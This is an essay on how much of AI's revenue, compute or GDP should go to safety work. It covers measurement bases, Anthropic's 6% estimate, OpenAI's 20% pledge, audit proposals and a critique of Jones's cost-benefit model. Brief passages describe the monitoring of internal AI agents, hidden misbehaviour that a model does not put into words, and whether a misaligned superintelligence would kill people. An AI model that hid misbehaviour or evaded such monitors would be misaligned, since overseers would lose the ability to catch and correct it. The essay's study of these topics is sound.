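# What Share of AI's Economic Returns Should Fund Safety and Alignment Work

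## What counts as AI's returns and what counts as safety spending

AI safety work is research and engineering that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It takes money, staff time and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, pay for some of it, as do governments and charities. All of them have to decide how much is enough. People who debate the amount often express it as a percentage, arguing that AI will make a great deal of money and that some share of that money should go into making it safe.

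The safety share is safety spending divided by a base, such as a developer's profit, its revenue or a country's gross domestic product. Two people can agree on "10%" and still be hundreds of billions of dollars apart if they use different bases. Ten percent of a developer's profit is nothing if the developer has no profit, but ten percent of its revenue may be several billion dollars. One percent of the gross domestic product of the United States is more than $300bn.

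### The possible bases

The broadest measure of AI's returns is its contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. This contribution is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without AI. Nobody can observe what GDP would have been, so every figure for AI's contribution is an estimate that depends on a model of the economy without AI.

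GDP also leaves out much of what users gain. If a parent pays $20 a month for an AI tutor but would have paid $100, GDP includes only the $20. The other $80 is consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. It is a real return on AI, but the developer never receives it and so cannot spend it.

Revenue is what customers pay. It has the large advantage that accountants can check it, but it can change quickly. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, cited *Financial Times* figures showing that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $47bn in May 2026 to $65bn in July. A fixed safety budget of $2bn a year would have fallen from 4.3% of revenue to 3.1% in those two months.

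Profit is a poor base for setting safety spending at companies growing this quickly. The research group Epoch AI cites projections, first reported by The Information, in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2bn in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5bn. A share of profit would then have provided no money for safety. By August 2026, according to the figures Willison passed on, the company expected a profitable third quarter.

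The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations as profit above the ordinary return on investment. Nearly all the rest went to customers. In his model, innovators initially capture only about 7% of the gains, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

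Nordhaus's 2.2% is the share of value that innovators keep as above-ordinary profit, not as revenue, most of which goes on costs such as chips and salaries. Suppose a developer makes $10 of above-ordinary profit on every $100 of revenue. By Nordhaus's ratio, that $10 corresponds to about $455 of total value. A safety budget of 4% of revenue is then $4 out of $455, or a little under 1% of the value created. His ratio is an average over a whole economy and half a century, and a developer with no close rival might keep far more than 2.2%. Even so, somebody who wants a share of AI's returns to society is probably asking for several times as much as somebody who names the same share of revenue, and most of the larger sum is in the hands of users, where only taxes or donations could reach it.

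The R&D budget is a narrower base, and closer to the decision a developer's managers face. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count labour, compute and other costs in total R&D spending. They define AI R&D to include safety and security research as well as capability research (work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety), so the base already includes safety spending. They think standard tax definitions of R&D could help with comparisons between companies, but warn that companies may classify their activities differently. Outsiders find the spending harder to break down. Epoch AI splits company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

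Developers have their own reasons to track compute closely, and it leaves physical traces. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Research compute covers training runs, experiments, tests and the AI agents that a developer's own researchers use. Total compute also includes idle chips and those that process customers' requests.

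"All compute" is also ambiguous about whose compute it means. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that the leading developers used less than half of it. One percent of the world's AI compute is a much bigger commitment than one percent of one company's.

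Measuring safety's share by compute also introduces a bias, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model. A skilled safety team with modest hardware will look smaller as a share of compute than as a share of payroll.

The last candidate is the projected future value of AI, for which forecasters can produce almost any number. They have to guess the size of the returns and choose a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later money counts for less. A trillion dollars that arrives in ten years is worth $614bn today at 5% a year and $386bn at 10%. Projected value can be a good reason to spend on safety now, but it is close to useless as a base for a budget because whoever chooses the forecast also determines the budget.

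### Safety spending and its hard cases

Safety spending is the money, staff time or compute that goes into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment work, which tries to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Safety spending is hard to separate from other spending because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable.

The cost of training a model to follow instructions is the hardest to classify, because a model that ignores its instructions is misaligned by definition and nobody will buy it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a single stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Epoch AI similarly notes that post-training, the refining that follows a model's first pass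 through huge amounts of text, can improve reasoning or stop the model from going along with malicious requests. No fact in the accounts settles how much of this spending counts as safety, so the split depends on convention.

One convention comes from people who want to slow AI development and need to check that a slowdown is real. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count work as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. They also want a definition that holds up when companies change or reframe their work to avoid it, though they acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

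This convention gives a minimum for the safety share. Anthropic followed something like it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 disclosure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, the company estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July, a figure that excludes work that helps both safety and capabilities.

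The same estimate left out the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers for misuse, such as help with weapons. Classifiers reduce harm, so they belong in safety spending, but they are a running cost that grows with the number of customers, not research. Dean and Larsen give them their own category, next to the one for serving customers. In their hypothetical disclosure, R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute and safeguard classifiers take another 4%, so adding the classifiers to the research doubles the figure. Dividing that sum by research compute would be an error, because research compute doesn't include the classifiers.

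Security spending is hard to classify for a different reason: it protects both the public and the company's commercial interests. A thief who copies a model can run it without any filters, but the model is also an asset worth billions, which any company would want to protect. A fair count would include only the security spending beyond what the company would want for purely commercial reasons, though an outsider will struggle to tell where that begins.

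Evaluations, the tests that developers run on models, are easier to classify. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen counts as safety spending, while testing whether it writes better code than a rival's model counts as product development. Both tests can use the same staff and software, so the classification has to depend on each test's purpose.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a better claim than most work to count entirely as safety spending. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from a long-term effort to understand models completely. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both are safety work in the ordinary sense, but a team that can trace why a model misbehaves can presumably also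 trace why it makes expensive mistakes, which would benefit the company commercially.

### Who gets the benefit

Much safety spending is easier to classify by asking who benefits. Some safety work mainly improves the company's own product, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. A company will pay for this without prompting because it makes the product more valuable. Other work mainly protects people who neither sell nor buy the product, such as the patients who would suffer most of the harm if a model helped a criminal attack a hospital. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. A company that looks only at its own accounts will spend too little on preventing such harm.

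Some safety work is also useful to other developers. A published method for detecting deception in models is a public good because everyone can use it without using it up, and nobody can easily keep others out. The hospital's protection also benefits outsiders, but work that protects outsiders doesn't always help other developers. For example, a misuse filter on one company's chatbot protects strangers but does nothing for a rival's chatbot. If a safety share counts all of this as one number, a developer will get equal credit for polishing its product and for solving a problem that every developer has.

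### One company, several percentages

The table shows a hypothetical company with revenue of $50bn a year. It spends $40bn on compute, of which $24bn goes to research. Staff and other research costs bring total R&D to $30bn. That total includes all $2bn of the company's safety spending, of which $1.44bn goes to compute.

| Base | Size of base | Safety spending counted | Safety share | One third of the base |
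|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $24bn | $1.44bn (compute only) | 6% | $8bn |
| All compute | $40bn | $1.44bn (compute only) | 3.6% | $13.3bn |
| R&D budget | $30bn | $2bn | 6.7% | $10bn |
| Revenue | $50bn | $2bn | 4% | $16.7bn |

The company could truthfully advertise 6.7% while a critic truthfully cites 3.6%. The size of a spending target also depends on what it is a share of. Some AI researchers have proposed a minimum of one third of R&D, which for this company would be $10bn, five times its current safety spending and 20% of its revenue. One third of revenue would be $16.7bn.

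The table omits profit because the invented numbers give only its maximum. Compute and the rest of R&D together cost $46bn, leaving $4bn for all other expenses and profit. The present safety budget is therefore at least half of any profit the company makes.

The amount of safety spending needed to reach one third of R&D also depends on where the new money comes from. If the company holds R&D at $30bn and moves $8bn from other research to safety, it reaches one third with $10bn of safety spending. If it keeps its other $28bn of research and adds safety work on top, total R&D grows too, so it needs $14bn of safety spending out of $42bn.

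The definition of safety can change the share even more than the choice of base. Suppose that $3bn of the company's R&D is training that makes its models both more obedient and more useful. If the company counts that training as safety, safety's share of R&D rises from 6.7% to 16.7% without any new work. A company could meet a spending target by relabelling existing work in this way.

Even an honestly reported share of a stated base gives only the size of a budget. Whether the budget should grow depends on the marginal benefit, which is what one more dollar of spending achieves. The first million dollars may pay for a test that catches a dangerous fault, while the million that brings the total to two billion may achieve very little.

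To compare that benefit with its cost, economists need to put a price on reduced risk. For risks of death, they use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay to cut small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10m and can expect to avoid one death. US agencies use a value of about $10m. At that value, and counting only deaths, the invented company's $2bn would have to prevent 200 expected deaths a year to be worth spending.

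## How much is spent on safety now, and how it is measured

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, one of the few concrete figures on safety spending inside a leading developer. According to IT之家, the company called the figure conservative because it excludes misuse classifiers and research that also helps capabilities. Outsiders don't know how much of that mixed research there is, so they can't tell how conservative the figure is.

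The exclusions that IT之家 lists leave it unclear whether the 6% includes Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company. In August, one system checked more than a billion actions before agents carried them out and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read the 50 or so most serious. This monitoring is safety spending by any ordinary definition, and nearly all of the spending is on compute.

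News reports also disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures, though both outlets agree that safety's share of research compute overall was 6%. IT之家 gives the 12% as safety's share of the compute in AI-driven R&D, the research that AI itself carries out. That would make safety's share about twice as large there as in the company's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety work.

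One week is a small sample because research compute use is uneven. A large training run can occupy many of a company's chips for weeks and then end. Suppose safety research uses 6 of the 100 units of research compute used in a week. If a training run ends and the total drops to 70 units, safety's share rises to 8.6%. If a new run raises the total to 150, the share falls to 4%, even though the safety team does the same amount of work in all three cases. A company that reports a single week can also choose one that makes its safety share look high, although a company trying to do that probably would not have chosen a week with a 6% share.

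IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. As agents take over work that staff used to do, spending moves from payroll to compute, so measuring safety's share of compute will capture more of the total effort than it does now.

Anthropic described the measurements as prototypes and expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor figures like these.

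### From a share to an amount of money

Converting the 6% into dollars requires a figure for spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $7bn on compute in 2024, of which about $5bn went on R&D. If OpenAI had given safety 6% of its research compute, it would have cost $300m, or 4.3% of its total compute spending. Those are 2024 costs at a different company, and the equivalent sums are surely much larger now.

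The same assumptions give a rough estimate of safety research's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If research still took five-sevenths of OpenAI's compute and safety took 6% of research, OpenAI's safety research used about 0.5% of the world total. If the same ratios held at all the leading developers, which together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, their safety research would have used at most about 2% of the total.

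Financial filings will help a little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a US company submits to regulators before selling shares to the public. US accounting rules require companies to report total R&D expense, so outsiders can get an audited figure to start from, but the rules don't require a separate line for safety. Taking 6% of reported R&D expense would not give Anthropic's safety budget, because R&D expense includes salaries as well as compute.

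### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a safety share in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

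The 20% that OpenAI pledged was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount, while its total compute kept growing. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If OpenAI's own compute had grown at that rate from July 2023, 20% of the original amount would have made up 8% of the total after one year, 3.2% after two years and about 0.5% after four. The real decline was probably steeper, because Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

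The wording also left the schedule open. It could mean a fifth of the July 2023 chips for all four years, or a total amount of chip time, mostly provided near the end. "Secured" might or might not include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even with full access to the company's records, an outsider would have struggled to tell in any given month whether OpenAI was on track.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn relied on unnamed sources, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

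That August, after US senators had asked about the commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as giving at least 20% of the company's computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Read literally, this has a much larger base than the 2023 pledge, because it covers all of OpenAI's compute and not just what the company held on one date. It also allows far more work to count, since the 2023 compute was for one research problem, while company-wide safety efforts could include misuse classifiers and perhaps part of ordinary model training. OpenAI could therefore break one version and keep the other. The original four-year period ends in July 2027.

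AI companies have also weakened voluntary promises that aren't about spending. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Keeping a promise to pause costs a company more than keeping a promise to spend, so it's a harsher test, but both depend on the company's willingness to keep its word when doing so becomes more expensive.

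### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The same report graded nine companies on safety. Google DeepMind got a C, the same as OpenAI and slightly below Anthropic's C+. Meta came fourth. xAI, now SpaceXAI, came seventh with a failing grade and did not answer the institute's survey. Seven outside reviewers scored the companies on 37 indicators, largely from public policies, research and disclosures. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. The grades don't measure what share of its money a company spends on safety, because a company could earn a decent mark for a careful policy with very little money behind it.

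Company accounts are little help in measuring safety spending. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, reported about $49bn of R&D spending for 2024, and Meta reported about $44bn. Both totals include projects such as Alphabet's self-driving cars and Meta's headsets, and neither has a separate figure for AI safety. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. That is fast, but the rest of the company was also growing, so these rates don't show whether the team's share of it increased. Neither the growth rates nor the R&D totals can be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

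### Governments and charities

Public money for AI safety has been small next to what developers spend on AI. In 2023 the UK government put £100m into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and supports research. Congress provided up to $10m for the US counterpart in the 2024 financial year. In 2024 Canada announced C$50m over five years for its own institute. In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15m fund for alignment research.

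Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. In February 2025 it invited applications for about $40m in grants for technical safety research. This was one funding round, and the organisation also funds AI policy work.

These figures are all more than a year old and cover different periods, so their sum would not be an annual total. Adding them would also count some money twice, because the Alignment Project's backers include charities and companies, among them Anthropic. But the gap between safety spending and AI revenue is too large for these problems to obscure. In July 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $65bn a year, the company took in $40m about every five and a half hours.

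### How to measure a compute share

Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 shows what would be needed to replace a one-week estimate with a regular series. They designed it to let developers prove they were slowing down, but the same records would also make it possible to calculate a safety share. They write that they are not very confident in any given detail and that they published quickly because they think the matter is urgent.

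The first step is a log of every job that runs on the company's chips, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Dean and Larsen want the company to record each job's chip type, time and who started it. For research jobs, the log would also store the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would store the model's name, the amount of text processed and the transcript, unless a customer's contract forbids keeping the transcript. Each research job's entry would also link to any agent that started the job and any jobs or agents it started. Without those links, an auditor at a company that uses many AI agents would have no easy way to learn what a large number of jobs were for.

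The company then has to convert different chips to one unit, such as H100 equivalents, and this conversion can change the result a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 200,000 hours on H100s while capability researchers use 800,000 hours on a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety has 20% of research compute by raw hours, but 9% in H100 equivalents (200,000 out of 2.2 million hours). The right ratio is also debatable, because a new chip may be three times as fast at one task and only twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

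AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities, counting mixed work as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything a developer does as capabilities. They prefer a narrower rule, partly because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute on safety. They also consider it unimportant how the rule treats work that needs little compute. That makes sense for slowing AI down, since small jobs barely affect the total, but it is less suitable for measuring safety, where a lot of useful work may consist of small jobs.

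A safety share also needs a finer division than Westover and Sheffield's scheme provides. Their non-capabilities group can include narrow product development as well as narrow safety work, so counting the whole group as safety could include a project to redesign a chatbot's menus. The company would have to split the group again, and it would have an incentive to classify too much of the work as safety.

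Idle chips, which include spares, chips down for repair and new racks not yet switched on, need their own category. In Dean and Larsen's example, they make up 7% of all compute. Non-capabilities R&D gets 4% of all compute, which is 4.3% of the compute in use and 5.9% of R&D compute. The last figure is close to Anthropic's 6%, but it comes from an illustration and is not a second measurement.

The other illustration shows the same company after it has shifted compute away from capabilities. Non-capabilities R&D rises from 4% of all compute to 11%, while capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19%. As a share of R&D compute, non-capabilities work rises from 5.9% to 37%, although the compute going to it has less than tripled. The share grows faster because total R&D compute has shrunk, so a reader who saw only that share would badly overestimate the increase in safety research.

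Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results about every two weeks, which would largely fix the problem of the single July week. Each report would give the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would pick at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that group belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misfiled project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would catch a misfiled project at most this often, since they would still have to recognise it from its description.

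At first, the report could be part of the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Dean and Larsen want it moved as soon as possible to disclosures where false statements carry real liability, such as financial ones. As a side benefit, they expect that a chief executive who might be liable for a wrong number will want people inside the company to check it first.

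The last step is an audit by a third party. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Reviewing jobs and their code helps only with the first task. The second requires an inventory of chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If its log, including recorded idle time, adds up to 15 million, the company has to explain the missing 1.8 million.

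An auditor with extensive access to a company may still be unable to publish much of what it learns. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had such access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

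A log of research jobs would contain the same sort of secrets, so the public would probably have to trust an auditor about the underlying records. The percentages should be easier to release because a rival could learn very little from them about how to build a better model. The 30 project descriptions should be fairly safe to release too, since they describe work that supposedly does little for capabilities. If a company wanted to redact them because they would help its competitors, the auditor would have good reason to ask whether that work was in the right category.

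## How much society should spend: weighing cost against reduced risk

Economists usually say a country should keep spending to reduce a risk until the next dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of it. Stanford economist Charles Jones made the most detailed attempt to work out that amount for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He asked what share of GDP people should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, and found that it was at least 1% a year in most of the cases he tried and about 8% on average.

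His formula is a good guide to what the answer depends on, but his larger numbers come from a mismatch of units. Correcting it changes his main result from 15.8% of GDP to zero. A big safety budget can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than his central 1% or spending reduces risk more effectively than he assumes.

### The Covid comparison

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, a death rate he puts at around 0.3%. To limit the danger, people cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI researchers think the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is at least 0.3%, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be reasonable.

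He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and he notes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to give up. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early death rate estimate of 0.44% and found that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The 1.3 million deaths also occurred despite the precautions, so comparing 4% with 0.3% doesn't show how much people gave up for each death they avoided.

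The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10m per death avoided, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person (Jones gives 5%). This is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk. The amount they should spend depends on how much of the risk that money can remove.

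### Jones's rule

The model has one person who stands for the whole population. This person has income *y*, spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as safety spending rises. The person gets utility (satisfaction) *u*(*c*) from consumption now and, if they survive, utility *V* from the rest of their life. A discount factor β makes later utility count for slightly less. The person picks *x* to make this total as large as possible:

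*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs *u*′(*c*), the utility of the last dollar consumed. It gains −δ′(*x*) × β*V*, the fall in risk that the dollar buys times the value of the life at stake. If the gain is larger, the person should move the dollar. They should stop when the two are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

To turn this into a share of income, multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by *c* × *u*′(*c*). The left side becomes *x*/*c*. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, *x*/*c* is the same as *s*/(1 − *s*). Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ then splits it into three factors:

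*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second factor, δ, is the risk itself, and the third is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption. When *s* is small, *s*/(1 − *s*) is almost equal to *s*.

Jones works an example with deliberately low values. If spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01%, from 1% to 0.9999%, then η is 0.01. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10m is worth around 180 years of consumption. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

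Because the three factors multiply, someone who thinks the risk is 5% should get an answer about five times as large as someone who thinks it is 1%, and someone who thinks safety spending is useless should get zero. But the factors change as spending rises. Later dollars reduce risk less than earlier ones, and people who have already given up a lot of consumption miss the next dollar more. Finding the best share therefore requires a full curve relating spending to risk.

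### The baseline and the simulations

Jones's curve divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, which he sets at 1%. He assumes that half of this risk is avoidable (φ = 0.5). He sets α, the effectiveness of spending, by assuming that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Under that assumption, the United States could spend about $31 trillion to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

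Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that society spends the same share of GDP in each year until then. Someone who is 40 today will by then have 30 years left to live rather than 40, so he reduces the value of life from $10m to $7.5m. Discounted at about 1% a year, that is roughly 120 times a year's consumption. He also assumes that a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much, and he gives no weight to future generations.

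With these assumptions, the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
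| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The recommended share falls if spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. Less effective spending reduces risk too little to justify its cost, while more effective spending achieves most of the reduction with a smaller sum.

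Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the avoidable fraction from none to all, and the value of a statistical life from $5m to $15m. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a recommendation of zero fell to 12.8%.

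These figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft. He repeated the simulation results in slides that August. In the abstract of the chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), he still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × *T* × *W* < 1, where ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, *W* is 0.6, which is half of 1% of 120. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the best amount is above zero. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero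 if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

### A mismatch of units

The error is comparing that product with 1. Multiplying ξ by *T* gives the effect of spending all of GDP for ten years, so the benefit must exceed ten years' GDP for the spending to be worthwhile. In the baseline it is only three years' GDP, so on this approximation a dollar of safety spending buys about 30 cents' worth of safety. On Jones's exact curve, where the first dollars do the most good, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth.

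Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, which is more than the reduction in risk is worth. The spending would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m per death avoided. Even removing the avoidable half of the risk would be worth only $50,000.

This is because Jones measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. If both use the same period, recommended spending is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 5%. It would also fall to zero in most of the simulated cases.

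His worked example has the same problem. The 1.8% is the total to spend over the whole period, expressed as a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it comes to 0.18% a year, or about $56bn a year for the United States.

For a ten-year period, Jones's spending recommendations are right for risks ten times as large as the ones he gave. His 8.3% recommendation applies to a risk of 5%, and his 15.8% recommendation to a risk of 10%. With his other baseline assumptions, safety spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%.

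### How big the risk is

The correction makes the size of the risk much more important. Jones chose 1% because he thought it was cautious. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. His large spending recommendations still hold at the survey's estimates but not at his own 1%.

The survey is weak support for a budget of trillions of dollars. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises similar worries about framing and overconfidence in his response to Jones's paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He also asks how people should decide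 when they don't know the probabilities at all. One approach is to act as if the worst plausible estimate were true, which favours spending more, at least if the money would still reduce the risk in that case.

Others question whether misaligned AI would want to hurt people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume the harm and leave out the AI's own incentives to help or harm humans. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligent AI would kill people only if it felt threatened by them, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them. This argument seems too quick because it covers only one motive for killing. It also doesn't address criminals who use AI to make a virus, a danger that Jones includes and that Gans thinks deserves more attention.

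### Whether the value of life fits extinction

US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, where the changes in risk are small, often around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and people don't have enough money to keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Jones's model accounts for this by making each remaining dollar matter more as safety spending cuts into consumption, so the value of life in dollars is nearly 30% lower when that spending reaches 15.8% of GDP.

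His model requires him to assume that human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of everyone's separate deaths, rather than a different kind of loss. The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed the paper for the NBER volume, doubts that societies behave as if this were true. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tested this using asteroids, which could also kill everyone and which governments can do something about.

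She estimates that the annual chance of an asteroid destroying the United States, or a large part of it, is about 2.4 in a million. If American efforts have halved that chance, they have reduced each person's risk of death by 12 in a million over ten years. Across 340 million people, that would be about 4,100 expected deaths avoided. The efforts cost roughly $3bn, or about $0.75m per expected death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5m that Jones uses.

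This probably makes the government look a little stingier than it is, because Chevalier's calculation counts asteroids big enough to destroy a city as if they would kill every American. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2m, still far below what agencies use for road or air safety.

Low spending on asteroid defence might mean that people care less about extinction than Jones assumes, that they find tiny probabilities hard to think about, or that governments prefer to leave shared dangers to others. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, so indifference is not a very convincing explanation. If governments underspend on asteroids by mistake, their record is a poor guide to what they should spend on AI, though it is better evidence of what they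 are likely to spend.

Chevalier also points out that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The global benefit is therefore larger than Jones's American figures show, but each government has less reason to pay for it.

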